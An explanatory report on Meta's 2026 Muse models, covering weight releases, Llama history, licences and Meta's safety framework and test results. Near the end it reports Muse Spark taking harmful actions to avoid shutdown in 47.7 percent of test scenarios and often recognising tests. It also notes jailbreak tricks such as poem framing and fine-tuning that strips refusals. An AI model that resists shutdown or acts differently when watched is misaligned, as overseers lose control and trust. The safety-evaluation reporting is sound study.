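# Meta's undecided release of the Muse Spark 1.3 weights, and its next model, Watermelon

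## What model weights are and how Meta's releases followed one another

Muse Spark 1.3 is a large language model that Meta released on 2 September 2026. Developers could pay to send it requests but could not download it. SiliconANGLE's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) and Outlook Business' *What Is Muse Spark 1.3?* both reported that Meta had not yet decided whether to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. A larger model, known as Watermelon, was already expected, and i-SCOOP's *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 makes agentic coding cheaper and more reliable* reported that a downloadable version of Muse Spark was on Meta's roadmap. On 12 October Meta released Watermelon under the name Muse Wonder but did not publish its weights. Three days later it published the weights of the downloadable version, a less capable model called Muse Spark Open.

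Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta, runs it as chief executive and controls a majority of its shareholder votes. Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI, became Meta's chief AI officer in June 2025, when Meta bought 49 percent of Scale for $14.3 billion, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Wang leads the unit that builds the Muse models, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta set up that summer.

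### What weights are

A language model is a very long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights. Text goes in as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. The program turns each token into a list of numbers, combines those with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them slightly, over an enormous quantity of text, until the predictions improve. A later stage, post-training, shapes how the model answers questions, uses tools and refuses requests. The weights hold what the model has learned in both stages, and the program that runs them is short by comparison.

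The weights are a file of billions of numbers. Someone who has the file can run the model and continue training it. SiliconANGLE calls the weights an "internal blueprint", but an engineer who looked at the numbers would not learn much about what the model will do.

Engineers also call weights parameters, and they measure a model's size by counting them. Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters, of which 2 billion process images and 28 billion handle text, according to *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) by Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for downloading models. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* points out that Glimmer is a dense model rather than a mixture-of-experts. In a dense model, all the weights in the text part work on every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, and a small routing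 component picks a few of them for each token, so the model has both a total size and an active size. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), so about 5 percent of its weights take part in producing any one token.

The total number of weights determines how much memory a machine needs, while the number of active weights largely determines how much computation each token takes. At two bytes per weight, a common format, Glimmer fills about 60 gigabytes, so Hugging Face can list a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 processor as the practical minimum for running it. Muse Spark Open would fill more than 1,600 gigabytes in that format. Meta ran it on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, so it must have stored each weight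 in roughly one byte or less. Apple's chip reads memory at 1.2 terabytes per second. At one byte per weight, reading all 816 billion weights for every token would take about two thirds of a second, which would make the model unusable on a desktop. Reading only the 42 billion active ones takes about a thirtieth of a second, which is tolerable.

### What publishing the weights changes

The weights of a closed model stay on computers that its maker controls. Users send their requests to those computers, where the maker can log, filter, charge for or refuse them. Once the maker publishes the weights, anyone can "download, inspect, and modify" the model (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

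Meta put the weights file for Muse Spark Open on Hugging Face and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Seven other companies, including Together AI, Groq and Nebius, run the model on their own machines and offer access to it. Someone who runs it at home sends no data to Meta.

Altering a model takes more hardware than running it, but not much more for a small model. Hugging Face lists one H100 processor as enough to adapt Glimmer with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Retraining all of Glimmer's weights takes eight H100s, which a university department can find. Muse Spark Open is 27 times larger and so harder to retrain, but Meta supplies software for this. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's team for that programming framework, announces support for further training of the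 model in a tool called TorchTitan.

A model also loses some of its safeguards when its weights are published. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports that Meta relies on safety post-training and system-level classifiers for Muse Wonder. A classifier here is a separate program that screens what goes into the model or comes out of it, and it runs on the maker's servers. A person who downloads a model gets the post-training, because that is in the weights, but does not get the classifiers unless they install some. Meta clearly considered this in October, since the PyTorch team writes that Muse Spark Open received extra safety post-training to resist misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". That training helps more against someone who merely types in a harmful request than against someone willing to retrain the model, because the tools that teach it a new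 task can also teach it to stop refusing.

A company that keeps its weights closed can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Meta can release a hosted model in stages. *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (Axios, 2026) reported that on 2 September Meta held back the model's "max reasoning" version pending more safety testing. Meta could also have switched the whole model off a week later. If Meta deleted Muse Spark Open from Hugging Face, it would stop new downloads from that page but would not affect the copies people already had. A licence gives Meta grounds to sue anyone who breaks its terms, but that person's copy would keep working.

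### Open weights, open source and API access

Journalists, and Meta itself, often write "open source" when they mean that people can download the weights. The PyTorch post has "open weights" in its title and then calls Muse Spark Open "a top open source choice for safety". In the strict sense, open source requires a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the work for any purpose. For AI systems, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition, also asks for the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled outsider to build a comparable system. A model can have open weights and meet none of these conditions.

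Meta's downloadable models have different licences. Glimmer comes under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits commercial use and modification. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed it as a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old", which covered the model family Meta built before Muse. Apache 2.0 meets the licensing part of the strict definition, but it does not require Meta to disclose what it trained Glimmer on. Muse Spark Open has Meta's own licence, with commercial terms under which "many developers" pay nothing, which implies that some do pay. SiliconANGLE describes open weights as something developers can modify as they like "without paying for it", which fits Glimmer better than Muse Spark Open.

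An API (application programming interface) lets a developer's program send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Developers usually pay by the token. Meta's page *Muse Spark 1.3* lists a standard price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, so a request with 100,000 tokens of code and a 10,000-token reply costs about 17 cents. The model can take in up to a million tokens at once, which i-SCOOP estimates is roughly 1,500 pages.

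Models with open weights can also be offered through an API. Developers can get API access to Muse Spark Open from any of the companies that host it, and those companies can compete on price. But every request to Muse Spark 1.3 ends up with Meta, because nobody else has the weights.

### Distillation, reasoning settings and the Intelligence Index

In distillation, a developer runs a large model, called the teacher, on many prompts and trains a smaller model to reproduce its outputs. Meta made Glimmer this way, with its closed Muse Spark as the teacher. A developer can thus give the public some of a closed model's ability by releasing a smaller model, without releasing the teacher's weights. The method needs only the teacher's outputs, so in principle a rival with API access can try it too.

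Recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much. The first Muse Spark, in April 2026, had three modes: instant, thinking and contemplating. In contemplating mode, several copies of the model proposed and refined solutions in parallel. Version 1.1 replaced these names with graded levels, and by version 1.3 the top two were "xhigh", for extra high, and "max". More reasoning generally gives better answers but uses more tokens, so it costs more and takes longer.

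Meta's page for Muse Spark 1.3 compares that model at max effort with Muse Spark 1.2 at xhigh, so part of any difference in their results may come from the extra reasoning and not from a better model. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) makes a more careful comparison in one place, where it plots each model at several effort levels and so gives a curve for each instead of a single figure.

Many accounts of these models rely on the Intelligence Index, a single score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates by running a set of benchmarks and combining the results. The version current in April 2026 had ten benchmarks, all of them tests of economically useful tasks, according to *Life After Llama*. Because Artificial Analysis does the testing itself, a developer cannot choose the prompts or leave out a bad result. The score still depends on the reasoning setting, and models use very different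 numbers of tokens to complete the index. The first Muse Spark used about 59 million, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at its max setting, used about 158 million. A combined score also hides differences between models, since one that is strong at coding and weak at law can tie with one that is strong at law and weak at coding. Artificial Analysis also changes the set of benchmarks between versions of the index, so scores from different versions cannot be compared.

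### The releases in order

According to Nolan, Meta launched the Llama family in February 2023. *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (Laurent, 2026) gives the dates for the four versions of Muse Spark. The main releases, excluding separate models for images and speech, were as follows.

| Date | Model | Did Meta publish the weights? | How people get access |
|---|---|---|---|
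| February 2023 | Llama | Only to approved researchers | Application to Meta |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Yes | Download under Meta's own licence |
| April to December 2024 | Llama 3, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 | Yes | Download under Meta's own licences |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Yes | Download under Meta's own licence |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | No | Free in Meta's own apps; API preview for selected partners |
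| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | No | Meta Model API, in public preview |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Not at release | Meta Model API; Muse Code, Meta's coding tool |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Yes | Download under Apache 2.0 |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | No, decision put off | Meta Model API; Muse Code; Meta's apps to follow |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | No | Meta Model API; Muse Code |
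| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | No | Muse Code, for subscribers |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Yes | Download under the Muse Model License; APIs of other companies |

*Meta Sparks A Price War* describes the Meta Model API as the company's first paid access to its models, so before July 2026 Meta had no paid access for a free download to undercut. Glimmer, the next model in either family with published weights, came sixteen months after Llama 4.

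Muse Spark Open is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2, with the additional safety training. According to the PyTorch team, it shares a base model, the network before post-training, with Muse Spark 1.3. The file Meta published on 15 October therefore has the same starting point as the model it had been undecided about in September, but lacks the post-training that produced version 1.3.

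## Llama from 2023 to 2025, open weights with conditions

Meta published the weights of Llama 2, 3 and 4 on the day it released each model, so anyone who had followed the company before 2026 would have expected the same for Muse Spark 1.3. Meta had restricted only the first Llama, which it announced in February 2023 as a research model in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It barred commercial use and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files for anyone to download, after which the application process did little to limit access.

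On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to businesses as well as researchers. Fortune (2023) quoted Zuckerberg's reason, that open source "enables many more developers to build with new technology", and reported a little-noticed clause that kept the largest rival companies from using it. Llama 3 followed in April 2024. Llama 3.1, released in July, included a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta, according to Time, presented as the first open model to match the best closed ones. Llama 3.2 added models that could accept images, and in December Llama 3.3 replaced the 70-billion-parameter version of 3.1 with a better one of the same size.

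### The July 2024 case for open weights

Zuckerberg published an open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", on the day Llama 3.1 came out. Its simplest argument was about money. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so they would lose customers to a free download of a comparable model. Meta makes its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research", a passage quoted a year later in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025). In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he had said more concretely that Meta gives away its infrastructure but not the code for Instagram, an argument that depends on a language model being infrastructure.

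He also expected outside developers to improve Meta's tools and to standardise on them. His model was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers organised production around them, prices fell, and Meta saved billions of dollars. He told Patel that outsiders might find a way to run Llama models 10 percent more cheaply, which would save Meta up to $10 billion on spending of $100 billion. He resented Apple's control over what Meta can build for the iPhone, and did not want a few closed AI companies to have the same control.

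The comparison with servers is weaker than it looks, because a factory that has tooled up for one server design cannot switch cheaply, while a developer can often replace one language model with another by changing a few lines of code. Patel raised this objection when he interviewed Zuckerberg again in April 2025 (*Mark Zuckerberg*), and added that Meta had changed architecture between Llama 3 and Llama 4. Zuckerberg answered that models carry values and that a foreign model might write code with hidden vulnerabilities. Those are reasons to want American models in wide use, but they do not show that developers who start with Llama will stay with it.

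He next argued that publishing one model would not give anyone "a massive advantage", because he expected AI development to stay competitive, with other models close behind Llama at any time. A rival who downloads Llama gains only the difference between Llama and whatever it could have used instead. This argument is strongest for a company that is not ahead. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported that some doubters suspected Meta had embraced open source because it was late to AI and wanted to break up the field with a free model. That motive is compatible with the argument. But in January 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead", as Willison recorded, and releasing a model that led by a wide margin would have given rivals much more.

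The letter's last main argument was that wide access is safer. On accidental harm, Zuckerberg cited the record of open-source software, where many people can look for faults and fix them. On deliberate harm, he argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check smaller bad actors. He added that China would probably steal closed models anyway, so keeping weights private would mostly hurt start-ups, universities and small businesses.

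Time put these claims to two critics. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, replied that some of the large actors are authoritarian states, which would use Llama to stay in power. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, argued that attack and defence are not symmetrical, because a virus can kill within days while a treatment can take years to develop. Miotti's argument is convincing for biology. In software, a defender with a stronger model may well find a hole first and patch it, but no amount of computing power can get a vaccine through trials in a week. Zuckerberg had partly conceded the point in April 2024. When Patel asked whether bioweapons might be different, he replied that he did not know "that everything in the world is like that", and he accepted that people acting in bad faith would try to remove a model's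 safety training.

### What the licences allowed

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) have the same main clauses. Anyone who accepts the terms may use, copy, change and redistribute the model for free. The best-known exception is that a company must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse, if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. Meta counts users only for that month, so a company that passes 700 million later keeps its rights. The count includes users of all these products, even those that don't contain Llama.

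Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that he wanted a share of the revenue when cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon resold Llama, and that Meta had made deals with nearly all the major cloud companies for Llama 2. The clause is an odd way to get that revenue, because a cloud company with few users can resell Llama and owe Meta nothing, while Apple needs permission even to use it in one of its own apps. Fortune's interpretation that Meta wanted to lock out rivals explains the wording at least as well.

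Anyone who distributes a product built on Llama must display the words "Built with Llama". Before Llama 3.1, the licence barred developers from using Llama's outputs to train other models. Llama 3.1 and later versions allow this if the new model's name begins with "Llama", according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. The change let outside developers distil Llama just as Meta released a 405-billion-parameter model that few of them could run cheaply.

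Every user must also comply with Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which rules out crimes such as fraud and human trafficking, but also whole fields of work, including military applications, controlled drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure. For example, Meta says an electric company may not use Llama to help manage Burlington's grid. The policy also forbids removing safety measures. Meta has little means of checking compliance because, as it confirms in the FAQ, it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a model that someone else runs. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations.

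Starting with Llama 3.2, Meta withheld the licence for its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies whose principal place of business is there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal, so a company based in Munich had no right to use either. But a company based in Chicago could build a product on Llama 4, have its Munich office do the programming and sell the product to customers in Germany. Meta gave no reason in the policy. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* attributed the exclusion to the transparency and compliance duties in the EU's AI Act.

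### Why the Open Source Initiative objected

The Open Source Initiative's ten-point definition of open source is much older than language models. It forbids licences from discriminating against persons or groups (point 5) or fields of endeavour (point 6). *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the organisation's response to Llama 2, argues that the limit on large companies breaks point 5 and the use policy breaks point 6.

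The organisation objected to the use policy because nobody can tell in advance which uses will turn out to be valuable. Linux, an open-source operating system, ended up in medical devices and aircraft because no licence prevented it. A ban on work with controlled substances could stop useful medical research, and even a rule that users must obey the law causes problems where laws conflict or are unjust. The organisation did not dispute Meta's right to set such limits, but it wanted Meta to stop calling Llama open source.

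Meta kept calling Llama open source. After the Llama 3 releases, Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* repeated the charge and added the exclusion of Europeans. It described the exclusion as covering anyone in the EU and any use of the model, which is broader than the actual clause. It also noted that Llama failed the old software definition, so there was no need to apply the organisation's newer definition for AI. Llama 4 would have had difficulty with the newer definition too, because it asks for information about training data, and Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gave Meta no credit on the question of which public datasets it had used.

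In the FAQ, Meta answers the question of whether Llama is open source by calling the licence "a bespoke commercial license", which comes close to conceding that it is not. Zuckerberg conceded less in April 2025, when Patel pointed out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its models under the very permissive MIT licence. He replied that the complaints came from "open-source purists" and not from companies, and that Meta would reconsider if the licence began to put people off. Meta chose a standard licence for Muse Glimmer in August 2026, then returned to its own terms for Muse Spark Open.

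### Llama 4 and the benchmark dispute

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, later than planned. *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4* (Jaiswal, 2025) cites a report by The Information that the model had fallen short of Meta's expectations in reasoning and mathematics. Meta published the weights of two models, Scout, with 109 billion total parameters, and Maverick, with 400 billion. Both have 17 billion active parameters.

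The dispute was about Maverick's score on Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena. Visitors to this site vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to their prompt, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gave a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. The version people could download was a different one, and it ranked 35th on the site by the time Patel asked Zuckerberg about it at the end of April. Zuckerberg said his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version that would rank near the top, and he took this as a reason to distrust the benchmark.

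Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But in a statement that Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* reproduced, the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". They also changed their policies.

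Meta had also made more attempts than most developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in one month before Llama 4. The site let a few favoured developers test privately and publish only the scores they liked. Every score contains some luck, so the best of many is usually too high. If 27 variants were equally good, the top score would on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. Singh and colleagues also trained models on Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 percent, the win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, which supports Zuckerberg's remark that tuning for the site is easy. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

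Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* traces a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test questions, to an anonymous post on a Chinese website. According to *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's vice-president for generative AI, called it "simply not true". Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which reported the interview, noted that he had had almost nothing to do with the language models since the first Llama. His account is consistent with the Arena episode but does not support the claim that Meta trained on test questions. He also said that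 Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

### Behemoth

Along with Scout and Maverick, Meta announced Behemoth, a much larger model with 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total. Meta had distilled Maverick from Behemoth. It reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on several science and mathematics benchmarks, but Meta did not release the weights because the model was "still training".

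Zuckerberg told Patel that month that Behemoth was "coming up" and would be Meta's first model at the frontier. He was less sure how people would use it, and thought most developers would want to distil it into something smaller. Meta had needed to build new infrastructure just to post-train it. In May, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that engineers were struggling to improve the model enough and that Meta had moved the release to "fall or later". Meta had never publicly promised a date. In August 2026, Meta's *Llama 4* page still offered only Scout and Maverick.

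Meta withheld its largest model, Behemoth, while publishing smaller ones trained on its outputs, a year before it did the same with Muse Spark and Glimmer. This is poor evidence that Meta had decided to close the weights, since it did not sell access to Behemoth either and reportedly delayed the model because it was not good enough.

### The July 2025 statement

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, about AI that would surpass human abilities. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not name any models or set a threshold for that decision.

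Investors asked him about it the same day. According to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he said that Meta's thinking had not "particularly changed", that it had never released everything and that it would keep publishing leading open models. But he also gave a reason for holding back that was unrelated to superintelligence. Some models were now so big that few others could use them, and he wondered whether sharing those was "primarily helping competitors".

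That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 letter. Meta gives away more than a little by releasing a model that mainly helps competitors, and few outsiders will improve or standardise on a model that hardly anyone can run. Size alone is a weak reason to keep the weights private, because cloud companies can host a model too large for ordinary developers to run, and developers could distil it, as he had suggested for Behemoth. His safety argument had also changed. In 2024 he had presented wide access as a protection against misuse, but now he suggested that Meta might have to limit it.

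In the April 2024 interview, Zuckerberg told Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything, and that if a model's abilities changed in kind and "it's not responsible to open source it, then we won't". Asked what sort of change he meant, he said it depended on whether Meta could mitigate the harmful behaviour, whatever it turned out to be. Patel suggested writing down in advance which capabilities would rule out a release, as other labs had done. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point" but said Meta was concentrating on present harms such as fraud and violence.

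His other condition was commercial. Patel asked whether he would give away a model that cost $10 billion to develop, and he answered, "As long as it's helping us." If the model became "more of the product itself", he said, releasing it would be a "trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think Meta was in that position in 2024. ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) records that on 9 July 2026 Meta renamed its Llama API the Meta Model API and dropped the 700-million-user limit from the terms of that service, which it now used to sell Muse Spark by the token.

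## Muse Spark in April 2026, closed weights and the safety tests

Meta released the first Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 inside its own products, without publishing the weights or selling access. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the model ran the Meta AI assistant in its app and on its website, and would come to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Meta's Ray-Ban glasses within weeks. Outside developers could use it only through a private API preview for partners Meta selected. This made Muse Spark harder to access than the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which developers can pay to use. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions.

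Meta called the model "small and fast by design" and planned to build larger ones with the same methods. Meta reported that Muse Spark scored 89.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, against 94.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and just under 93 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Muse Spark beat all three on a hard set of health questions, but Meta admitted it was behind in coding and long autonomous tasks. Meta also said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation.

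### How the scaling framework works

Meta had rewritten its safety rules the day before. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* explains how the company tests "frontier" models for catastrophic risks and what it does about the results. A model counts as frontier if its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, or if it is likely to exceed Meta's existing models, or the most advanced models anywhere, in one of the risk areas. So does a model that is likely to match one Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards.

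In each of three risk areas, Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent and works backwards to the tests. In the chemical and biological area, one outcome is that people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact. Meta then describes threat scenarios that could lead there, such as a small group learning to carry out complex laboratory work. Next it lists the abilities a model would need to help, including graduate-level biology and explaining technical material to non-experts, and chooses tests for them. The cybersecurity outcomes are cheap attacks on whole networks, automated discovery and use of unknown software flaws, and very large-scale fraud. In the third area, loss of control, Meta worries about losing its ability to evaluate a model before deployment or monitor it afterwards.

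Meta includes an outcome only if it can trace a plausible path to that outcome, the harm would be devastating, and nobody could undo it in time. The outcome must also be impossible today with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Meta's baseline is therefore a world without such AI, even though anyone can already download a good model.

Meta first tests a version of the model without safeguards and gives it one of three risk levels. The change log at the end of the framework also lists what its 2025 version, then called the Frontier AI Framework, prescribed for each level.

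| Level | When a model reaches it | Rule since April 2026 | Rule in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | "Deploy" | "Release" |
| High | Its deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | "Deploy with mitigations" | "Do not release" |
| Critical | Its further development could substantially contribute to one, or its deployment could uniquely enable one and no safeguard would help in the planned setting | "Develop with mitigations" | "Stop" |

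At the high risk level, Meta must restrict access to the weights and may deploy the model only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. At the critical level, the same condition applies to deployment, and Meta may continue development only if it judges the risk acceptable.

In 2025 Meta mainly considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which it defines as being an essential controlling factor. Now the model only has to "substantially contribute", which means being a material factor. Meta therefore puts models into the upper levels more readily, but those levels no longer require it to stop. Meta adopted these rules on 7 April and the next day released Muse Spark, which it had rated high before safeguards. The old rules might not have blocked the release, because Meta might not have rated the model high under the stricter 2025 wording. The new framework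 also added loss of control as a risk area and committed Meta to publishing a report on each frontier release.

Some thresholds are quite exact. For cybersecurity, the model first attempts simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which it must break into a small practice system and find a hidden piece of text. If it solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta treats it as high until it has tried harder tasks. To keep that rating, it would have to do something like break into a realistic company network without setting off an alarm. The biological thresholds require more judgement, because Meta has to decide from many different tests whether a model would materially help someone.

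The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk make these decisions. They assign the risk level, and either can ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the release. The director works under the chief AI officer, Wang, who must approve deployment and also runs the unit that builds the models. Meta's board oversees compliance in general, and employees can report breaches anonymously, but those reports also reach Wang and the director.

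### The rules for publishing weights

The framework neither bans open-weight models nor gives them a separate risk level. Meta lists five kinds of deployment: internal use, access for a few vetted parties, trials on a small share of users, closed release in its products, and "open release". The same three risk levels apply to all five, but the tests differ.

Meta assumes that an attacker can only send prompts to a closed model, including elaborate ones meant to trick it out of refusing. Before releasing a model's weights, Meta must also consider attackers who train the model further. The framework therefore requires Meta to train the model in the dangerous subject itself, to estimate the greatest capability an outsider could get from it. Meta must also update its published report when it moves a model from closed to open release.

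The rating also depends on how Meta plans to deploy the model. A model that could uniquely enable an attack is rated critical only if Meta cannot reduce the risk "in the proposed deployment context". If the safeguards work only on Meta's servers, Meta could release a model in its apps but have to withhold the weights. Passing the tests does not oblige Meta to publish anything, since the framework allows "additional factors", possibly including commercial interests, to affect the final decision.

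### Why Meta rated the biological risk high

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, describes tests on three versions of the model. The first was Muse Spark by itself. The second was a "helpful-only" version without the usual alignment training, which Meta used where refusals would have hidden what the model could do. The third was Meta AI, the complete product, with its classifiers and instructions.

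Meta started with tests of dual-use knowledge, which is useful for both ordinary research and weapons. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety had developed three of them. Muse Spark scored 54.4 percent on problems in molecular biology, 49.7 on virology experiments and 55.7 on work with human pathogens. Meta describes these scores as well above the expert baseline. Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta had given away a year earlier, scored 41.2, 26.1 and 44.9. The gap was largest in virology, where Muse Spark got nearly twice as many questions right. But Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with open weights, scored 41.6 in virology and 53.8 on human pathogens, so Muse Spark was not far ahead of what people could already download.

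Muse Spark's results on practical biology tasks were uneven. With software tools, the helpful-only version scored 96.8 percent at designing DNA fragments that fit together and 92.3 percent at writing instructions for a laboratory robot. It scored 54.1 percent at changing sequences to get past the screening for dangerous DNA orders. On harder computational biology tasks, Muse Spark averaged 46.2, well below GPT-5.4's 58.5.

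Meta acknowledges that dual-use scores do not show whether a model would help with an actual attack, so it worked with the company Faculty and outside specialists on 44 tasks that resemble the bottlenecks an attacker would face. It ran them on an isolated computer cluster. Fifteen tasks concerned chemical agents, 16 biological agents and 13 the planning and execution of an attack. Experts wrote a scoring scheme for each task. Meta took up to ten answers per task and called the model "possibly enabling" if it earned at least 50 percent of the points on average, and "likely enabling" if it earned 70 percent or more.

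The helpful-only version of Muse Spark reached at least the lower mark on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, 8 of the 16 biological ones and 12 of the 13 operational ones. (Meta's text gives 53 percent for the biological tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 16 comes to that.) A second group of consultants reviewed some of the tasks and answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers. Meta concluded that it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a threat scenario, and rated Muse Spark high.

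Meta ran the same tasks on three open-weight models, which it did not name. The best of them reached the mark on 8 chemical, 9 biological and 12 operational tasks, a total of 29 out of 44, compared with 30 for Muse Spark. Someone looking for this kind of help could apparently have got about as much from a model already on the internet.

The comparison is less precise than the numbers make it look. Meta used that same open-weight model to grade all the answers, including the model's own, which it may well have graded generously. The specialists disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an attempt, so Meta left those "critical failures" out of the scores. None of the models had tools or internet access, and Meta expects that Muse Spark would do significantly better with them. Still, if the numbers are roughly right, publishing Muse Spark's weights would have added less danger than the word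 "high" implies. Meta's rules do not take that into account, because they compare the model with a world without general-purpose AI. The rule makes sense, because if every developer could excuse a release by pointing to the previous one, no release would ever count as dangerous.

Meta rated the other two areas moderate or lower. On a single attempt, Muse Spark solved 65.4 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a standard hacking benchmark, compared with 93.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It solved 70 percent of isolated hacking tasks but none of the ten tasks that required a chain of steps across several machines.

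The loss-of-control results are less reassuring. In the Agentic Misalignment test, which includes situations where a model can act harmfully to avoid being shut down, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. The framework gives 50 percent as an example of the highest acceptable rate, so Muse Spark narrowly passed a generous limit. Meta gave its moderate rating mainly because the model struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing its assigned task worse.

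The testing group Apollo Research also found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model the group had examined before. In Meta's own tests, the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 19.8 percent of samples from public benchmarks but 2.0 percent of those from internal ones. Meta found that this awareness had some effect on the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities.

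### The safeguards and the remaining risk

Meta names three kinds of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The first is refusal, which comes partly from the model's training and partly from systems around it. Meta also has ways to deter people who keep trying, and it monitors users over long periods for patterns that no single request would reveal. It does not describe these measures in detail, because that would make them easier to evade.

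It does report that Meta AI refused 98.0 percent of the harmful requests on BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about 95 percent, GPT-5.4 about 75 percent and Kimi K2.5 21 percent. On Meta's own chemical weapons prompts, Meta AI refused 99.4 percent. Meta then applied five known tricks for getting past refusals to the biological prompts, such as hiding the request in a poem or an encyclopedia article, and Meta AI still refused at least 92.6 percent of them. These results are far above the framework's example of an acceptable result, but that standard is low, at 80 percent for plain requests and 40 percent when such tricks are used.

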